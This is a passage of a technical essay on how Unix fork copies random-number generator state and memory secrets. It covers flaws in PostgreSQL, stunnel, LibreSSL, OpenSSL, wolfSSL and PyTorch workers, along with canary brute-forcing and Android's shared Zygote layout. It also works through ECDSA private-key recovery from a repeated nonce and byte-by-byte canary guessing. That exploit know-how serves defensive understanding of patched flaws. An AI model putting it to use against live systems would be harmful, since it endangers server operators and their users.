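A harder objection came from people who use fork to copy a running process. A maintainer of rr, a debugger that records and replays programs, found the paper's arguments strong but worried about losing fork's fast copy-on-write snapshots. Redis depends on the same feature. Baumann and colleagues accept that a replacement is necessary, and write that existing proposals for a separate snapshot call do not yet cover every use. It is unclear how many programs need such a copy. One LWN commenter informally traced fork and exec calls for several hours and found that the two counts matched to within 5%, which suggests that most forks on that machine led to an exec.

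In *Fork considered harmful*, a post to The Unix Heritage Society's mailing list, Cross (2019) disliked the paper's tone but found its substance "largely on point". He described a middle way from Akaros, another research system, in which the parent creates a process, sets up its files and environment, and only then allows it to run. Cross thought this kept much of the elegance of fork without its bad behaviour. It is also close to what Baumann and colleagues propose, so the two sides differ little on how to start a new program. They still disagree, mostly about how much work it would take to change existing software and about programs that really do need a copy.

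### Python changes its default

Python's multiprocessing module runs functions in separate processes, and for years it did so on Linux by forking without exec. That is exactly the case in which the child cannot keep to the list of safe functions. Python's *multiprocessing* documentation describes three ways to start a process:

- With `fork`, the child is a copy of the current process.
- With `spawn`, the parent starts a new Python interpreter and passes it only what it needs. This is slower.
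- With `forkserver`, the program starts a separate server process, which forks a new child on each request. The server normally has only one thread, so it can usually fork safely.

Python 3.8 made `spawn` the default on macOS, where system libraries may start threads of their own. Since version 3.12, Python has issued a warning if it detects other threads when a program forks. When *gh-100228* introduced the warning, the detection worked only on Linux and macOS. In version 3.14, `forkserver` became the default on Linux and most other POSIX systems. Fork is no longer the default on any platform, so a program that needs it must select it explicitly.

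*Switching default multiprocessing context to "spawn" on POSIX as well* argued for the change on the grounds that many users had threads without knowing it. Importing NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, starts a group of threads. One developer posted a short program in which a thread prints "hello" a thousand times while the main thread starts a child process that does nothing. The program deadlocked fairly reliably on Linux.

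The change breaks some working programs. A forked child already has all the parent's objects in memory, but with `spawn` or `forkserver` the parent must convert the function and its data into bytes and send them, and Python cannot convert every object. Supporters of the change preferred an immediate error to a random hang. They chose `forkserver` over `spawn` because it keeps most of fork's speed.

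In *Concerns regarding deprecation of "fork()" with alive threads*, a library author objected to the warning. His library used locks and fork handlers carefully and had worked well with fork so far. Smith told him he had not lost compatibility with fork, because "you never actually had it in the first place". The Python interpreter calls functions that are not async-signal-safe, so no Python code can follow the POSIX rule in a forked child. The library author eventually agreed that people in his position should design the feature differently or stop supporting fork.

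## PostgreSQL and stunnel: child processes that repeated random numbers

A child process that inherits the state of a random-number generator keeps working, and its output still looks random. The fault shows only when someone compares that output with another process's, so it is harder to notice than a hang caused by an inherited locked mutex.

### Why adding the PID is not enough

Each child starts with a copy of its parent's generator state, so it will draw the same numbers as its siblings unless it mixes in something of its own. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, tried to prevent repeats by mixing the calling process's PID into the output. In simplified form, a process with generator state $S$ gets $H(S, \text{PID})$, where $H$ is a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work back from the result. Children with PIDs 901 and 902 get $H(S, 901)$ and $H(S, 902)$,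 which differ, and someone who sees one value cannot compute the other without knowing $S$.

But many systems assigned PIDs only up to 32,768 and then reused those that had become free. If child 901 exits and the kernel later gives its PID to another child of the same parent, that child also starts with $H(S, 901)$ unless $S$ has changed. As long as the parent draws no random numbers and mixes in nothing new, $S$ stays the same, and the parent can give its children at most about 32,000 different sequences.

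### A dictionary of PostgreSQL's random numbers

PostgreSQL's main server process, the postmaster, forks a child for each connection. Kreen (2012), in *pgcrypto seeding problem when ssl=on*, reported that the postmaster seeded OpenSSL's generator as it started up if an administrator had enabled encrypted connections. Every child then inherited a generator that appeared ready to use, and did not seed it again. What made one child's numbers different from another's depended on the settings:

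| Encryption on the server | This connection | Starting point of the child's generator |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Unencrypted | A fresh seed of its own |
| Enabled | Encrypted | The postmaster's state, the PID and the time |
| Enabled | Unencrypted | The postmaster's state and the PID |

So an administrator who enabled encryption weakened the random numbers in sessions that didn't use it. The weakness affected pgcrypto, an optional module that lets users encrypt data or request random bytes in a database query.

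Lane at first doubted that an attacker could exploit this. Noah Misch replied with an example. Suppose an application creates each long-term encryption key by connecting to the database, requesting 16 random bytes and disconnecting. Sixteen bytes allow $2^{128}$ keys, far too many to try, but between two restarts of the server the application can receive only $2^{15}$, or 32,768, of them.

An attacker with an ordinary database account can connect repeatedly, each time asking for the PID and 16 random bytes. Misch expected the attacker to cover 95% of the PIDs easily, building a dictionary of most keys the application could have created since the last restart. The attacker would need a new dictionary after each restart. If the server restarted monthly, a year's dictionaries would hold fewer than 400,000 keys, and a computer could quickly try them all on a stolen file.

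The flaw was catalogued as CVE-2013-1900, and commenters on the Linux distributor Red Hat's bug report disagreed about its severity. One rated it "of very low severity" unless the attacker could read the generator's internal state. The hash function cannot be reversed, so a user could not calculate another session's numbers from their own. A second commenter replied that the attacker could collect all 32,000 or so sequences. This commenter admitted that the scenario was "a bit hypothetical", but called the claim that an attack was impossible without internal access "just wrong".

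The first commenter then conceded the point. They had wrongly assumed that the postmaster drew random numbers between forks, which would have changed $S$ each time and made the dictionary useless. They still thought the attack difficult, because the output also depends on how many bytes a program requests in one call, and an attacker would need to know or guess that number.

*PostgreSQL security update* (Solar Designer, 2013) raised much the same puzzle. If OpenSSL mixed in the PID correctly, one child's output should not make another's predictable. The post suggested that attackers might be able to read a child's memory, that OpenSSL's mixing might be faulty, or that PostgreSQL's developers had overestimated the risk. But the dictionary attack works even if the mixing is perfect and $S$ stays secret, because the attacker gets the same PID as the victim and lets PostgreSQL do the calculation.

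### Whose job is it to reseed?

Kreen first proposed that pgcrypto mix in the time of day. Lane objected that this would leave any other code that used OpenSSL's generator unprotected. Misch had suggested wiping the generator in every new child, so that it would get a fresh seed from the kernel the next time the child requested random numbers. Kreen came to prefer this too.

Lane worried that an attacker could open connections in bulk and drain the kernel's supply of unpredictable data, which would make other programs wait. Kreen thought this unrealistic, since Linux has a random source that never makes programs wait. Misch found in a test that reading ten million bytes from that source cut the kernel's estimate of its supply from 2,839 bits to 212. On Linux, PostgreSQL itself would not have to wait, but programs using the kernel's other random source, which can block, might.

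In March 2013 Lane adopted the reset after all. In *pgsql*, the message accompanying the change, Lane (2013) acknowledged that there were slightly more efficient methods but thought this one "the most future-proof against SSL-related code changes". The first corrected releases were 9.2.4, 9.1.9, 9.0.13 and 8.4.17, according to GCVE's *GSD-2013-1900*.

Such a change later stopped the reset from working. Gustafsson (2020), in *OpenSSL randomness seeding*, reported that the function PostgreSQL called had silently stopped doing anything in OpenSSL 1.1.0. PostgreSQL's child processes still generated different random sequences, because OpenSSL had also changed what it mixed into its seed. Gustafsson proposed a different call that would force a reseed in every OpenSSL version PostgreSQL supported.

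Weimer (2013), in *CVE-2013-1900 looks like an OpenSSL bug*, had argued that instead of PostgreSQL fixing the problem, OpenSSL should reseed itself, either through a fork handler or when it detected a new PID. Kreen had earlier given a reason why a library cannot safely wipe its generator by itself. A server might set up encryption and then, for security, confine itself to an empty directory tree from which it can't open the kernel's random source. If the library then discarded its old state, it might have nothing to replace it with. But Gustafsson's discovery shows the risk of leaving the job to applications, since PostgreSQL's protection depended on a library function that its developers did not control.

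### stunnel and the one-second window

The program stunnel encrypts network connections for software that can't encrypt them itself. It can handle each connection in a thread or in a forked child. Adamantiadis and Trojnara warned in *Private key leak via weak OpenSSL PRNG handling with FORK threading* that the forking version could expose the server's private key, the secret it uses to prove its identity. This flaw is CVE-2014-0016.

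As in PostgreSQL, the children inherited the same generator state and differed by PID. OpenSSL also mixed in the time at the start of each encrypted connection, but only in whole seconds, so two children could produce the same random output only if they had the same PID within the same second.

When a kernel assigns PIDs in order, it has to run through its whole range within one second before two children can get the same PID in that second. Random assignment makes a repeat more likely. If 100 children start within a second, each exits before the next one starts, and the kernel picks each PID at random from 32,768, the chance that at least two share a PID is about 14%. Adamantiadis, who found the flaw, knew of only one system that assigned PIDs at random, OpenBSD.

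A server was exposed only if all of these were true:

- It ran stunnel 2.00 to 4.56.
- stunnel forked a child for each connection. Versions before 3.0 did so, and later ones did if the build process detected or selected that mode.
- The server's certificate used an ECDSA or DSA key. These are two related methods of making digital signatures.
- OpenSSL was older than version 0.9.8j or ran in FIPS mode, which follows US government rules for cryptography.

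Adamantiadis and Trojnara recommended stunnel 4.57 or later, but *CVE-2014-0016 Detail* (2014), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists every version before 5.00 as affected. The advisory gave the flaw a base score of 2.6 out of 10.

### How one repeated nonce reveals a private key

To sign a message with ECDSA, the signer first computes its digest $h$, a number that a hash function derives from the message. The signer then picks a secret random number $k$, which must be different for every message. Cryptographers call such a use-once value a nonce. From $k$ the signer calculates a number $r$, then combines it with the private key $d$:

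$$s = \frac{h + r d}{k} \bmod n$$

The signature consists of $r$ and $s$. The number $n$ is a public prime, and "mod $n$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. Dividing by $k$ here means multiplying by the number whose product with $k$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$. An observer who knows the message can compute $h$, but still has one equation with two unknowns, $k$ and $d$.

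Now suppose two children sign different messages with the same $k$. Since $r$ depends only on $k$ and public values, it is the same in both signatures, and an observer can spot the repeat. The two equations are

$$s_1 = \frac{h_1 + r d}{k}, \qquad s_2 = \frac{h_2 + r d}{k} \pmod n$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the term $rd$, leaving $s_1 - s_2 = (h_1 - h_2)/k$. The observer can solve this for $k$ and then put $k$ back into the equation for $s_1$ to get the private key:

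$$k = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{s_1 - s_2} \bmod n, \qquad d = \frac{s_1 k - h_1}{r} \bmod n$$

Small numbers are enough to follow the calculation. Let $n = 101$, $r = 5$, $d = 37$ and $k = 11$, with digests $h_1 = 21$ and $h_2 = 64$. (In real ECDSA $r$ comes from a calculation on a curve; here it is simply given.) Dividing by 11 means multiplying by 46, because $11 \times 46 = 506$, which is one more than $5 \times 101$. The signer gets:

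- $s_1 = (21 + 185) \times 46$. Since 206 leaves remainder 4, this is $4 \times 46 = 184$, which leaves 83.
- $s_2 = (64 + 185) \times 46$. Since 249 leaves remainder 47, this is $47 \times 46 = 2162$, which leaves 41.

The observer knows $n$, $r$, both digests and both values of $s$, and does all the arithmetic modulo $n$. The difference between the digests is $21 - 64 = -43 \equiv 58$, and the difference between the signature values is $83 - 41 = 42$. Dividing by 42 means multiplying by 89, so $k \equiv 58 \times 89 = 5162 \equiv 11$. Then $s_1 k - h_1 = 83 \times 11 - 21 = 892 \equiv 84$. Dividing by $r = 5$ means multiplying by 81, which gives the private key, $84 \times 81 = 6804 \equiv 37$. Real keys use much longer numbers, but the calculation has the same steps.

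Adamantiadis wrote an exploit for stunnel and described the result in *OpenSSL and LibreSSL PRNG, what’s different?* on his blog, 0xbadc0de.be. The exploit could detect when two children's generators were in the same state, but it could not extract the key from stock OpenSSL. OpenSSL's signing function mixed the message's digest into the generator before choosing $k$. Two children with identical states but different messages therefore used different values of $k$, so the subtraction above no longer worked. OpenSSL's FIPS module lacked this step, although its more recent versions seeded the generator from a high-resolution timer. The exploit succeeded in a rigged test against LibreSSL, an offshoot of OpenSSL that had removed the step.

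### Deriving the nonce from the message

A signer can also choose $k$ without a random-number generator. 0xbadc0de.be quotes the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who traced the idea to proposals by George Barwood and John Wigley in early 1997. The signer computes $k$ by hashing the private key together with the message or its digest:

$$k = H(d, h)$$

Outsiders cannot calculate $k$, because they do not know $d$. Different messages give different nonces. If two children sign the same message, they use the same $k$ but also produce the same signature. An observer learns nothing new, because both differences in the formula for recovering $k$ would be zero.

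This works after a fork because the nonce does not depend on any state that must change between signatures. Hashing the key with a count of earlier signatures would also give a new nonce each time within one process, but after a fork the parent and child would have the same count and use the same nonce for their next messages. Bernstein preferred to use neither counters nor random input, so that signing needs no stored state.

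Adamantiadis wanted to hash the random output, the key and the message together, in case the generator failed. An OpenBSD developer objected in the comments that adding known data to truly random data gains nothing, and said the solution was to build excellent generators. Adamantiadis replied that even a sound generator can repeat its output if an administrator restores a virtual machine to an earlier snapshot. Both his formula and Bernstein's still protect the key when that happens.

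Neither formula would have helped pgcrypto's users. A program that asks for a new encryption key needs a value that nobody can predict, and it has no message or older secret to derive one from, so it must reseed.

### The same "random" images in machine learning

Copied generators also cause trouble when there is no attacker. People who train image models often alter each picture slightly, for instance by cropping it at a random position, so that the model sees more variety. This is called augmentation. PyTorch, a neural network library, can spread this work over several worker processes, which it traditionally forked on Linux. Many programmers chose the random positions with NumPy, whose generator the workers inherited.

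The original report is issue 5059 in PyTorch's bug tracker, "np.random generates the same random numbers for each data batch". A later forum thread, *Randomness in weight init is not guaranteed on linux*, links to it and to the change that closed it. The release notes for PyTorch 1.9 compare the behaviour before and after that change. In the example, two workers handle two items each, and each item gets a random whole number below 10,000:

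| Version and pass through the data | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8.1, first pass | 340, 7512 | 340, 7512 |
| 1.8.1, second pass | 340, 7512 | 340, 7512 |
| 1.9.0, first pass | 8715, 5555 | 6379, 1432 |
| 1.9.0, second pass | 1374, 996 | 143, 3507 |

In the old version, the workers generated the same random numbers because they started from the same state. The second pass repeated those numbers because the main process had not used NumPy's generator in the meantime, so it forked the new workers from the same state. If eight workers each cropped 1,000 images, the first pass would use 1,000 random positions instead of 8,000, and the next pass would use the same 1,000.

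When this happens, nothing crashes and the model still trains. A blog post, *the quest for prng*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark from April 2021 that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". It also reports that Tanel Pärnamaa analysed thousands of public projects that loaded their own data with PyTorch and concluded that the vast majority were affected. The post argues that the behaviour is a feature, which is reasonable for NumPy, since a copied generator should continue from the state it was given. But the affected programmers had only asked PyTorch for more workers, and many would not have known that this involved a fork.

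PyTorch now reseeds the workers itself. As PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker* shows, it adds each worker's number to a common base seed, so with a base of 5,000, workers 0 and 1 get 5,000 and 5,001. These seeds go to PyTorch's generator and to Python's. NumPy's generator gets a separately calculated seed because, as PyTorch's *Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding* explains, Python and NumPy use the same algorithm and would produce the same sequence from the same seed.

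This covers only NumPy's global generator. Programs can also create their own generator objects, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) leaves seeding them to the user. If a generator object is stored with the data, every worker can therefore still receive a copy of it in the same state.

That mistake has turned up in inference-perf, a tool for measuring the performance of language-model servers. *RNG state synchronization issue across worker processes*, a bug report by yangligt2, describes the problem. The tool was supposed to send prompts made of random text, but it created one NumPy generator object and copied it to each worker, so all the workers produced the same sequence of text. When the prompts were all the same length, every request was identical. A server that reuses its earlier work on repeated text could then look faster than it is. The tool copied the generator by converting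 it to bytes and sending it to the workers, so switching from fork to spawn would not have prevented the repeats.

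## LibreSSL, OpenSSL and wolfSSL: how a library can miss that it was forked

An encryption library can reseed itself after a fork only if it can detect the fork. The return value of 0 goes to the code that called fork, usually the main program, and the library's own memory is identical in both processes, so the library needs some other sign that it is running in a copy. Three libraries handled this badly enough to need a security fix, and each fix relied on a sign that can also fail.

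### LibreSSL and the grandparent's PID

OpenBSD's developers started LibreSSL, their offshoot of OpenSSL, in 2014. That July they released versions 2.0.0 and 2.0.1 for Linux and other systems, as previews for people to test.

LibreSSL's generator stored the PID of the process that had last used it. When a program asked for random bytes, LibreSSL compared the stored PID with the current one and reseeded if they differed. This was safer than OpenSSL's method of mixing the PID into the output. Suppose a server with PID 500 forks a child with PID 901, and a later child gets 901 again. Both children start with 500 as the stored PID, so both reseed, and the dictionary attack on PostgreSQL would not work.

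The check fails when a process has the same PID as the stored one. A child can't have its parent's PID, because the parent is still running at the moment of the fork. But if a grandparent has exited, the kernel can give its PID to a grandchild. Ayer, in *LibreSSL's PRNG is Unsafe on Linux*, published a program that makes this happen. LibreSSL's developers later added it to their own tests as *pidwraptest.c*. With the PID from Ayer's run, it works like this:

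1. The grandparent, PID 2728, asks for 32 random bytes. LibreSSL seeds the generator and stores 2728.
2. The grandparent forks a middle process, which gets a copy of the generator and of the stored PID. The middle process never asks for random bytes, so the stored PID stays at 2728.
3. The grandparent asks for 32 more bytes, prints them and exits. The kernel can now reuse its PID.
4. The middle process forks one child after another. Each child exits at once unless its PID is 2728.
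5. Eventually a child gets PID 2728 and asks for 32 bytes. The stored and current PIDs match, so LibreSSL does not reseed, and the child prints the same 32 bytes as the grandparent.

When Ayer built the program with OpenSSL, the grandchild again got its grandparent's PID, but the two processes produced different outputs. After each fork, the program calls `RAND_poll`, which adds a fresh seed in OpenSSL but did nothing in LibreSSL. Ayer's only workaround was to request one random byte in the middle process, which would make LibreSSL reseed and update the stored PID.

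### Was the test realistic?

LibreSSL's developers thought Ayer had exaggerated the danger. Bob Beck told the security news site Threatpost that the flaw was real but "fairly minor", because "real applications don't work the way the author describes". Threatpost's article *‘Overblown’ LibreSSL PRNG Vulnerability Patched* quotes Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, calling the test "simply unrealistic".

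Another LibreSSL developer set out the conditions for the fault in *wrapping pids for fun and profit* (2014). The grandparent must use the generator both before and after it forks, the middle process must not use it, and the grandparent must exit before the grandchild starts. The kernel must then give the grandparent's PID to the grandchild, which it will not do while that number still identifies a process group. The developer knew of only one common reason to fork twice in a row, to detach a program and run it in the background, and in that case the grandparent does nothing interesting before it exits. Web servers that fork workers in advance don't meet the conditions either, because their main process keeps running. A simpler test program in the same post also showed the fault on OpenBSD 5.5, so the problem was not confined to Linux.

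In *Re: CVE request*, Felker (2014) doubted that the flaw deserved an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Felker argued that a program that forks without calling exec already risks problems with threads and exposes all of the parent's data to the child.

Ayer agreed that the program's structure was unusual, but replied that nobody could check every program that used OpenSSL, and that attackers often find ways to create unlikely conditions. He also pointed out that LibreSSL was supposed to be a drop-in replacement, yet a program that called `RAND_poll` after every fork was safe with OpenSSL and could become unsafe just by switching to LibreSSL. This last argument is the strongest, because it holds however rarely a grandchild gets its grandparent's PID.

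The researcher who had found the stunnel flaw tested how much damage a missed fork could do. According to 0xbadc0de.be, he built stunnel 4.56 with LibreSSL 2.0.1 and added one line that made the PID function return 31337 in every process. LibreSSL never detected a change, two connections used the same generator state, and his exploit recovered the server's private key from the repeated nonce. Without the added line, each child's PID would have differed from the stored one and LibreSSL would have reseeded. Because he forced LibreSSL to miss the fork, the test gives no evidence about how often that would happen.

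### A fork handler, and how to bypass it

Within days, the developers released LibreSSL 2.0.2, which registered a fork handler to trigger a reseed in the child, so the grandchild's PID no longer mattered. Ayer called this a huge step in the right direction but still wanted a working `RAND_poll`, because a program can create a process without running any handlers. On Linux, the C library's fork function runs the handlers. A program that makes the kernel's `clone` system call directly skips them, including the one that would reseed the child's generator.

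Software that sets up containers has often done this. A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the system, and it can have its own PID numbering, starting at 1. A process that is PID 1 in one container can use `clone` to start another container, whose first process is also PID 1. The handler does not run and the PID does not change, so both methods fail.

In January 2016 OpenBSD changed LibreSSL's Linux code to reseed whenever the PID is 1. According to the commit message, a program could still call `clone` directly and then fork until it matched some other PID. A later version, in OpenBSD's *arc4random_linux.h*, uses both a PID check and a fork handler, but according to a comment in the file, unusual calls to `clone` can bypass them.

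### OpenSSL 1.1.1: a protection switched off by default

OpenSSL's developers rewrote their random-number generator for version 1.1.1 and announced that the new one would be fork-safe. They used a fork handler that added 1 to a counter in each child, and the generator reseeded when the counter no longer matched the value it had stored.

The handler was on by default at first, but the developers later changed the default for unrelated reasons. According to the message accompanying the repair, which Caswell (2019) circulated in *OpenSSL_1_1_1-stable update*, the generator then "failed to keep its promise". Unless a program had explicitly asked for fork handlers when it started OpenSSL, a child's counter always matched its parent's, so the child did not reseed.

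This flaw is CVE-2019-1549. OpenSSL (2019) rated its severity as low and noted one partial mitigation, that the generator also mixed in a high-precision timer reading. Parent and child would usually request random bytes at slightly different times and so get different output, which made a repeat much less likely but still possible. NVD's *CVE-2019-1549* lists versions 1.1.1 to 1.1.1c as affected.

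In OpenSSL 1.1.1d, the developers dropped the counter and compared PIDs, the method that LibreSSL's developers had found insufficient five years earlier. A grandchild with its grandparent's PID can still pass this check, though the timer makes identical output unlikely. OpenSSL's developers also added a test that forks a process and fails if the child does not reseed, which would have caught the original mistake.

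OpenSSL had rejected PID checks long before. In an early change to the library, Möller advised against them because threads that shared the same memory could have different PIDs. With a PID check, the generator would have reseeded each time a different thread used it.

### wolfSSL: a reseed that had no effect

The encryption library wolfSSL has a compatibility layer, a set of functions with the same names as OpenSSL's, which lets programs written for OpenSSL use wolfSSL instead. In versions before 5.8.2, released in July 2025, the layer's `RAND_poll` fetched fresh random data from the system but never fed it to the generator. The patches in Tyagi (2026), in *wolfssl*, show the missing step. A program that called `RAND_poll` after a fork, as OpenSSL's documentation advised, could get the same random bytes in parent and child. This was a mistake, unlike in LibreSSL, where `RAND_poll` had done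 nothing by design.

According to wolfSSL's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, the flaw, CVE-2025-7394, affected only applications that did all of the following:

- used the OpenSSL compatibility layer;
- called `RAND_bytes`, the layer's function for random data, themselves;
- forked.

The bug did not affect wolfSSL's own encrypted connections, which use separate generators. A server that forked for each connection but left all the cryptography to wolfSSL was safe. One that also called `RAND_bytes` to create, say, login tokens could give two users the same token.

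The developers corrected `RAND_poll` and also made the generator store its PID and reseed when the PID changes. The PID check covers programs written by people who didn't know they had to call `RAND_poll`. It has the same gap as the one in LibreSSL 2.0.1, but a program can now close it with an explicit reseed. Debian's *CVE-2025-7394* still lists the wolfSSL package in the older release "bullseye" as vulnerable, and calls the flaw minor and the fix hard to adapt to that version.

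### Memory that the kernel wipes in the child

PID checks and fork handlers run in the process's own code, and the kernel can copy a process without running that code. The kernel takes part in every fork, so it can leave a sign in the child's memory. OpenBSD's *MINHERIT(2)* (2024) describes how a program can use the `minherit` call to mark pages that the child will receive filled with zeros. This zero-fill feature first appeared in OpenBSD 5.6 and later in FreeBSD 12.0, according to FreeBSD's *MINHERIT (2)* (2017). Linux added an equivalent, MADV_WIPEONFORK, in version 4.14.

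A library can use one such page to detect a fork:

```
page = new_page()
wipe_on_fork(page)
page.flag = 1

random_bytes(n):
    if page.flag == 0:    # this process is a new copy
        reseed()
        page.flag = 1
    return generate(n)
```

The flag stays at 1 in the parent but starts at 0 in a child, so the child's first request for random bytes triggers a reseed. This method passes Ayer's test. The middle process starts with a flag of 0 and never requests random bytes, so the grandchild's flag is also 0, whatever its PID.

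van Riel (2017), in *mm,fork*, gave the bypassing of fork handlers as one reason for adding the feature to Linux. The check is also cheap, since it takes one read from memory, whereas a PID check may need a system call each time. Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, measured OpenSSL's default generator of the time with and without a check of this kind and found no significant difference in speed.

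A contributor to the mailing-list thread *WIPEONFORK in Linux 4.14* pointed out that the kernel wipes whole pages. If a programmer marks memory that came from `malloc`, the kernel may also wipe the allocator's own records on that page, which will break memory allocation in the child. The library therefore has to request separate pages from the kernel.

BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL, recently switched to wiped memory to detect forks on OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Those systems have a call, `rfork`, that skips fork handlers, as `clone` does. BoringSSL's *Fork detection* says the change would probably not affect any real software and was there "to be sure". A new test failed on both systems without the change and passed with it.

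### Asking the kernel every time

A library does not need to detect a fork if it keeps no random number generator of its own and passes each request to the kernel. The kernel's generator is outside the process, so fork does not copy it.

In 2014 this was awkward on Linux, because a program normally had to open the device file `/dev/urandom`. That file might not exist in a restricted directory tree, and a process that had run out of file descriptors could not open it. LibreSSL then fell back on sources such as the time and memory addresses, which Ayer considered too weak. Linux now has a system call, `getrandom`, that needs no file. Brooker and colleagues still reject it as a general replacement, because many programs need random numbers faster than repeated system calls can supply them, and because so much existing software would have to change.

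| Method | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| PID check | A descendant with the stored PID, through reuse or because both processes are PID 1 in their own containers |
| Fork handler | Direct `clone` calls, `rfork`, POSIX's new `_Fork`, or a default that leaves the handler off |
| Memory wiped in the child | A kernel without the feature, or a copy of the whole virtual machine |
| Kernel randomness for each request | A copy of the whole virtual machine, if its kernel does not reseed |

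None of the four helps with a number that the program drew before the fork. If a parent generates an encryption key and then forks, and both processes use the key as if it were their own, the key is a duplicate even though the generator worked correctly. Brooker and colleagues describe the same problem for copied virtual machines. To avoid this, the program has to generate such values after the copy.

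### Who should reseed?

OpenSSL used to leave reseeding after a fork to applications. Its wiki page *Random fork-safety* stated that OpenSSL "cannot fix the fork-safety problem" and recommended, among other remedies, calling `RAND_poll` or `RAND_seed` in the child. A later note on the page says that these concerns mostly no longer apply after the rewrite in version 1.1.1.

LibreSSL's developers took the opposite view. One of them called the need for a function like `RAND_poll` "a serious design flaw". An OpenBSD developer explained in the comments on 0xbadc0de.be that maintaining a random number generator is not an application's main purpose, so its developers will forget to do it. OpenBSD had removed two functions for manual reseeding in October 2013, after its developers found no application that used them correctly.

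A commenter on Ayer's post searched the source code of Debian and OpenBSD packages for `RAND_poll`. Only five programs or libraries used it safely, including the anonymity software Tor. Another ten or so called it but didn't always check that it succeeded. Ayer replied that some programs might reseed in other ways, and that the function should still work for programs that use it carefully. The search was informal, but it supports the OpenBSD developers' claim that most applications will not do the reseeding themselves.

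Even programmers who know about the problem can choose a weak remedy. In 2016, a user proposed that the web language PHP call `RAND_poll` once per request. A maintainer replied on PHP's bug tracker that this was "quite overkill" and slow, and asked whether mixing in the PID would be enough. OpenSSL already mixed in the PID, and this failed because PIDs can be reused. Reseeding may also take less time than the maintainer feared. Brooker and colleagues later measured about 11 microseconds to fetch 32 bytes from `/dev/urandom` and feed them to OpenSSL's generator.

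Van Riel also argued that a program's author cannot be expected to know what to reset after a fork, because the program may use many libraries, each with its own internal state and in many versions. That is a good reason to make the library responsible by default. But a library's developers cannot foresee every way of copying a process, and it would take them little work to also provide the explicit reseed that Ayer requested. A program that calls `clone` directly, for example, could then reseed in the child even if the library missed the copy.

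## Servers and phones whose child processes share the same memory secrets

Reseeding after a fork does not replace secrets the parent generated beforehand. Two such secrets protect programs against a common kind of bug, and both become weaker when many processes share them.

### The canary and the memory layout

When a program calls a function, it records where in the code to continue afterwards. It keeps this return address on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the function's own variables. Suppose a function sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and copies the name in without checking its length. A longer name overwrites the memory after the 64 bytes, which may include the return address. A carefully chosen name could then make the program continue somewhere else in its code.

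A stack canary is a secret value that the program puts between a function's variables and its return address. Before the function returns, the program compares this value with a reference copy kept elsewhere. If the two differ, something has overwritten the stack, and the program stops. On 64-bit machines the canary is eight bytes long.

Address randomisation places a program's code, libraries and stack at unpredictable locations, so an attacker who can overwrite a return address doesn't know which address to put there.

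A process gets fresh values for both secrets when it calls exec, but fork copies the existing ones.

### Why a replacement child helps the guesser

Many servers, including Apache and nginx, replace a worker process that crashes, so an attacker who crashes one by guessing the canary wrong can try again. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) showed how much this helps an attacker. If the main process forks the replacement without calling exec, the new worker has the same canary and memory layout as the one that crashed, so each wrong guess permanently rules out a value.

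This matters most if the outsider can test the secret one byte at a time. An eight-byte secret has $2^{64}$ possible values, and finding it whole takes about half that many guesses on average, $2^{63}$ or roughly $9.2 \times 10^{18}$. A single byte has only 256 possible values and takes 128.5 guesses on average, so eight bytes in turn take

$$8 \times \frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 256}{256} = 8 \times 128.5 = 1028$$

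At a thousand guesses per second, the first search would take almost 300 million years and the second about one second. Petsios, Kemerlis and colleagues (2015) write in *DynaGuard* that a byte-by-byte search needs at most 2,048 guesses and that the weakness had been known since 2006.

If each replacement worker drew its own canary, learning the first byte of one worker's canary would not help the outsider guess the next worker's. The outsider would have to get all eight bytes right at once, which would take $2^{64}$ guesses on average, only twice as many as guessing a fixed canary all at once. Renewing the canary helps mainly because the outsider can no longer find it one byte at a time.

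Bittau and colleagues applied the same reasoning to addresses. On 64-bit Linux at the time, an address had 28 random bits. Guessing the whole address at once took about 134 million tries on average, but guessing it byte by byte took about 640. Their complete attack succeeded on the three servers they tested in under 4,000 requests and 20 minutes.

One of the three, the database MySQL, runs as a single process, and after a crash a script starts the program again with exec. The attack still worked, because this build left the main program's code at a fixed address and the bug bypassed the canary. If the build had randomised that address too, the attack would have failed on MySQL. It would still have succeeded on nginx and on the third server, a small test program, because both forked their workers.

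The attack also needs a suitable bug and repeated access to the same server. If a company spreads requests over several machines, guesses may reach machines with different secrets, unless the machines are copies of one snapshot. Administrators can also wait before replacing a crashed process. Bittau and colleagues calculated that with a 30-second delay, a version of their attack that needed 1,000 requests would take about eight hours. The delay gives someone time to notice the attack, but it also lets anyone who can crash the server keep it out of service.

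### One layout for every Android app

On Android phones, different apps share a memory layout. Android apps run on a runtime, software that executes their code and is slow to start. So when the phone boots, Android starts one process, Zygote, which loads the runtime and the most commonly used libraries. To open an app, Android forks Zygote, and the child loads the app's own code. Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* explains that this saves time and, through copy-on-write, memory.

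The child does not call exec, so it keeps Zygote's memory layout. *From Zygote to Morula* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2014) found that all running apps had the common libraries, about 27 MB of executable code, at the same addresses. Restarting an app did not move its code.

To defeat address randomisation, an attacker usually needs two bugs in one program, one that reveals an address and one that corrupts memory. Programs rarely have both, but with Zygote the bugs can be in different apps. A music player that reveals the address of a library also reveals where that library is in the browser, because the address is the same in both. A malicious app installed by the user doesn't need the first bug, since it can look up its own addresses. Lee and colleagues demonstrated attacks on the Chrome browser and the VLC media player, but knew of no public case of anyone defeating Android's address randomisation.

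Processes can also share addresses without fork. Bittau and colleagues noted that Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X chose new locations for system libraries only when the computer restarted.

### Morula: calling exec in advance

The simplest remedy is to start every app from scratch, with its own layout, but Lee and colleagues found that this made apps open about 3.5 seconds later. Their alternative, Morula, does the slow work before the user asks for an app. (In embryology, a zygote divides to form a morula.)

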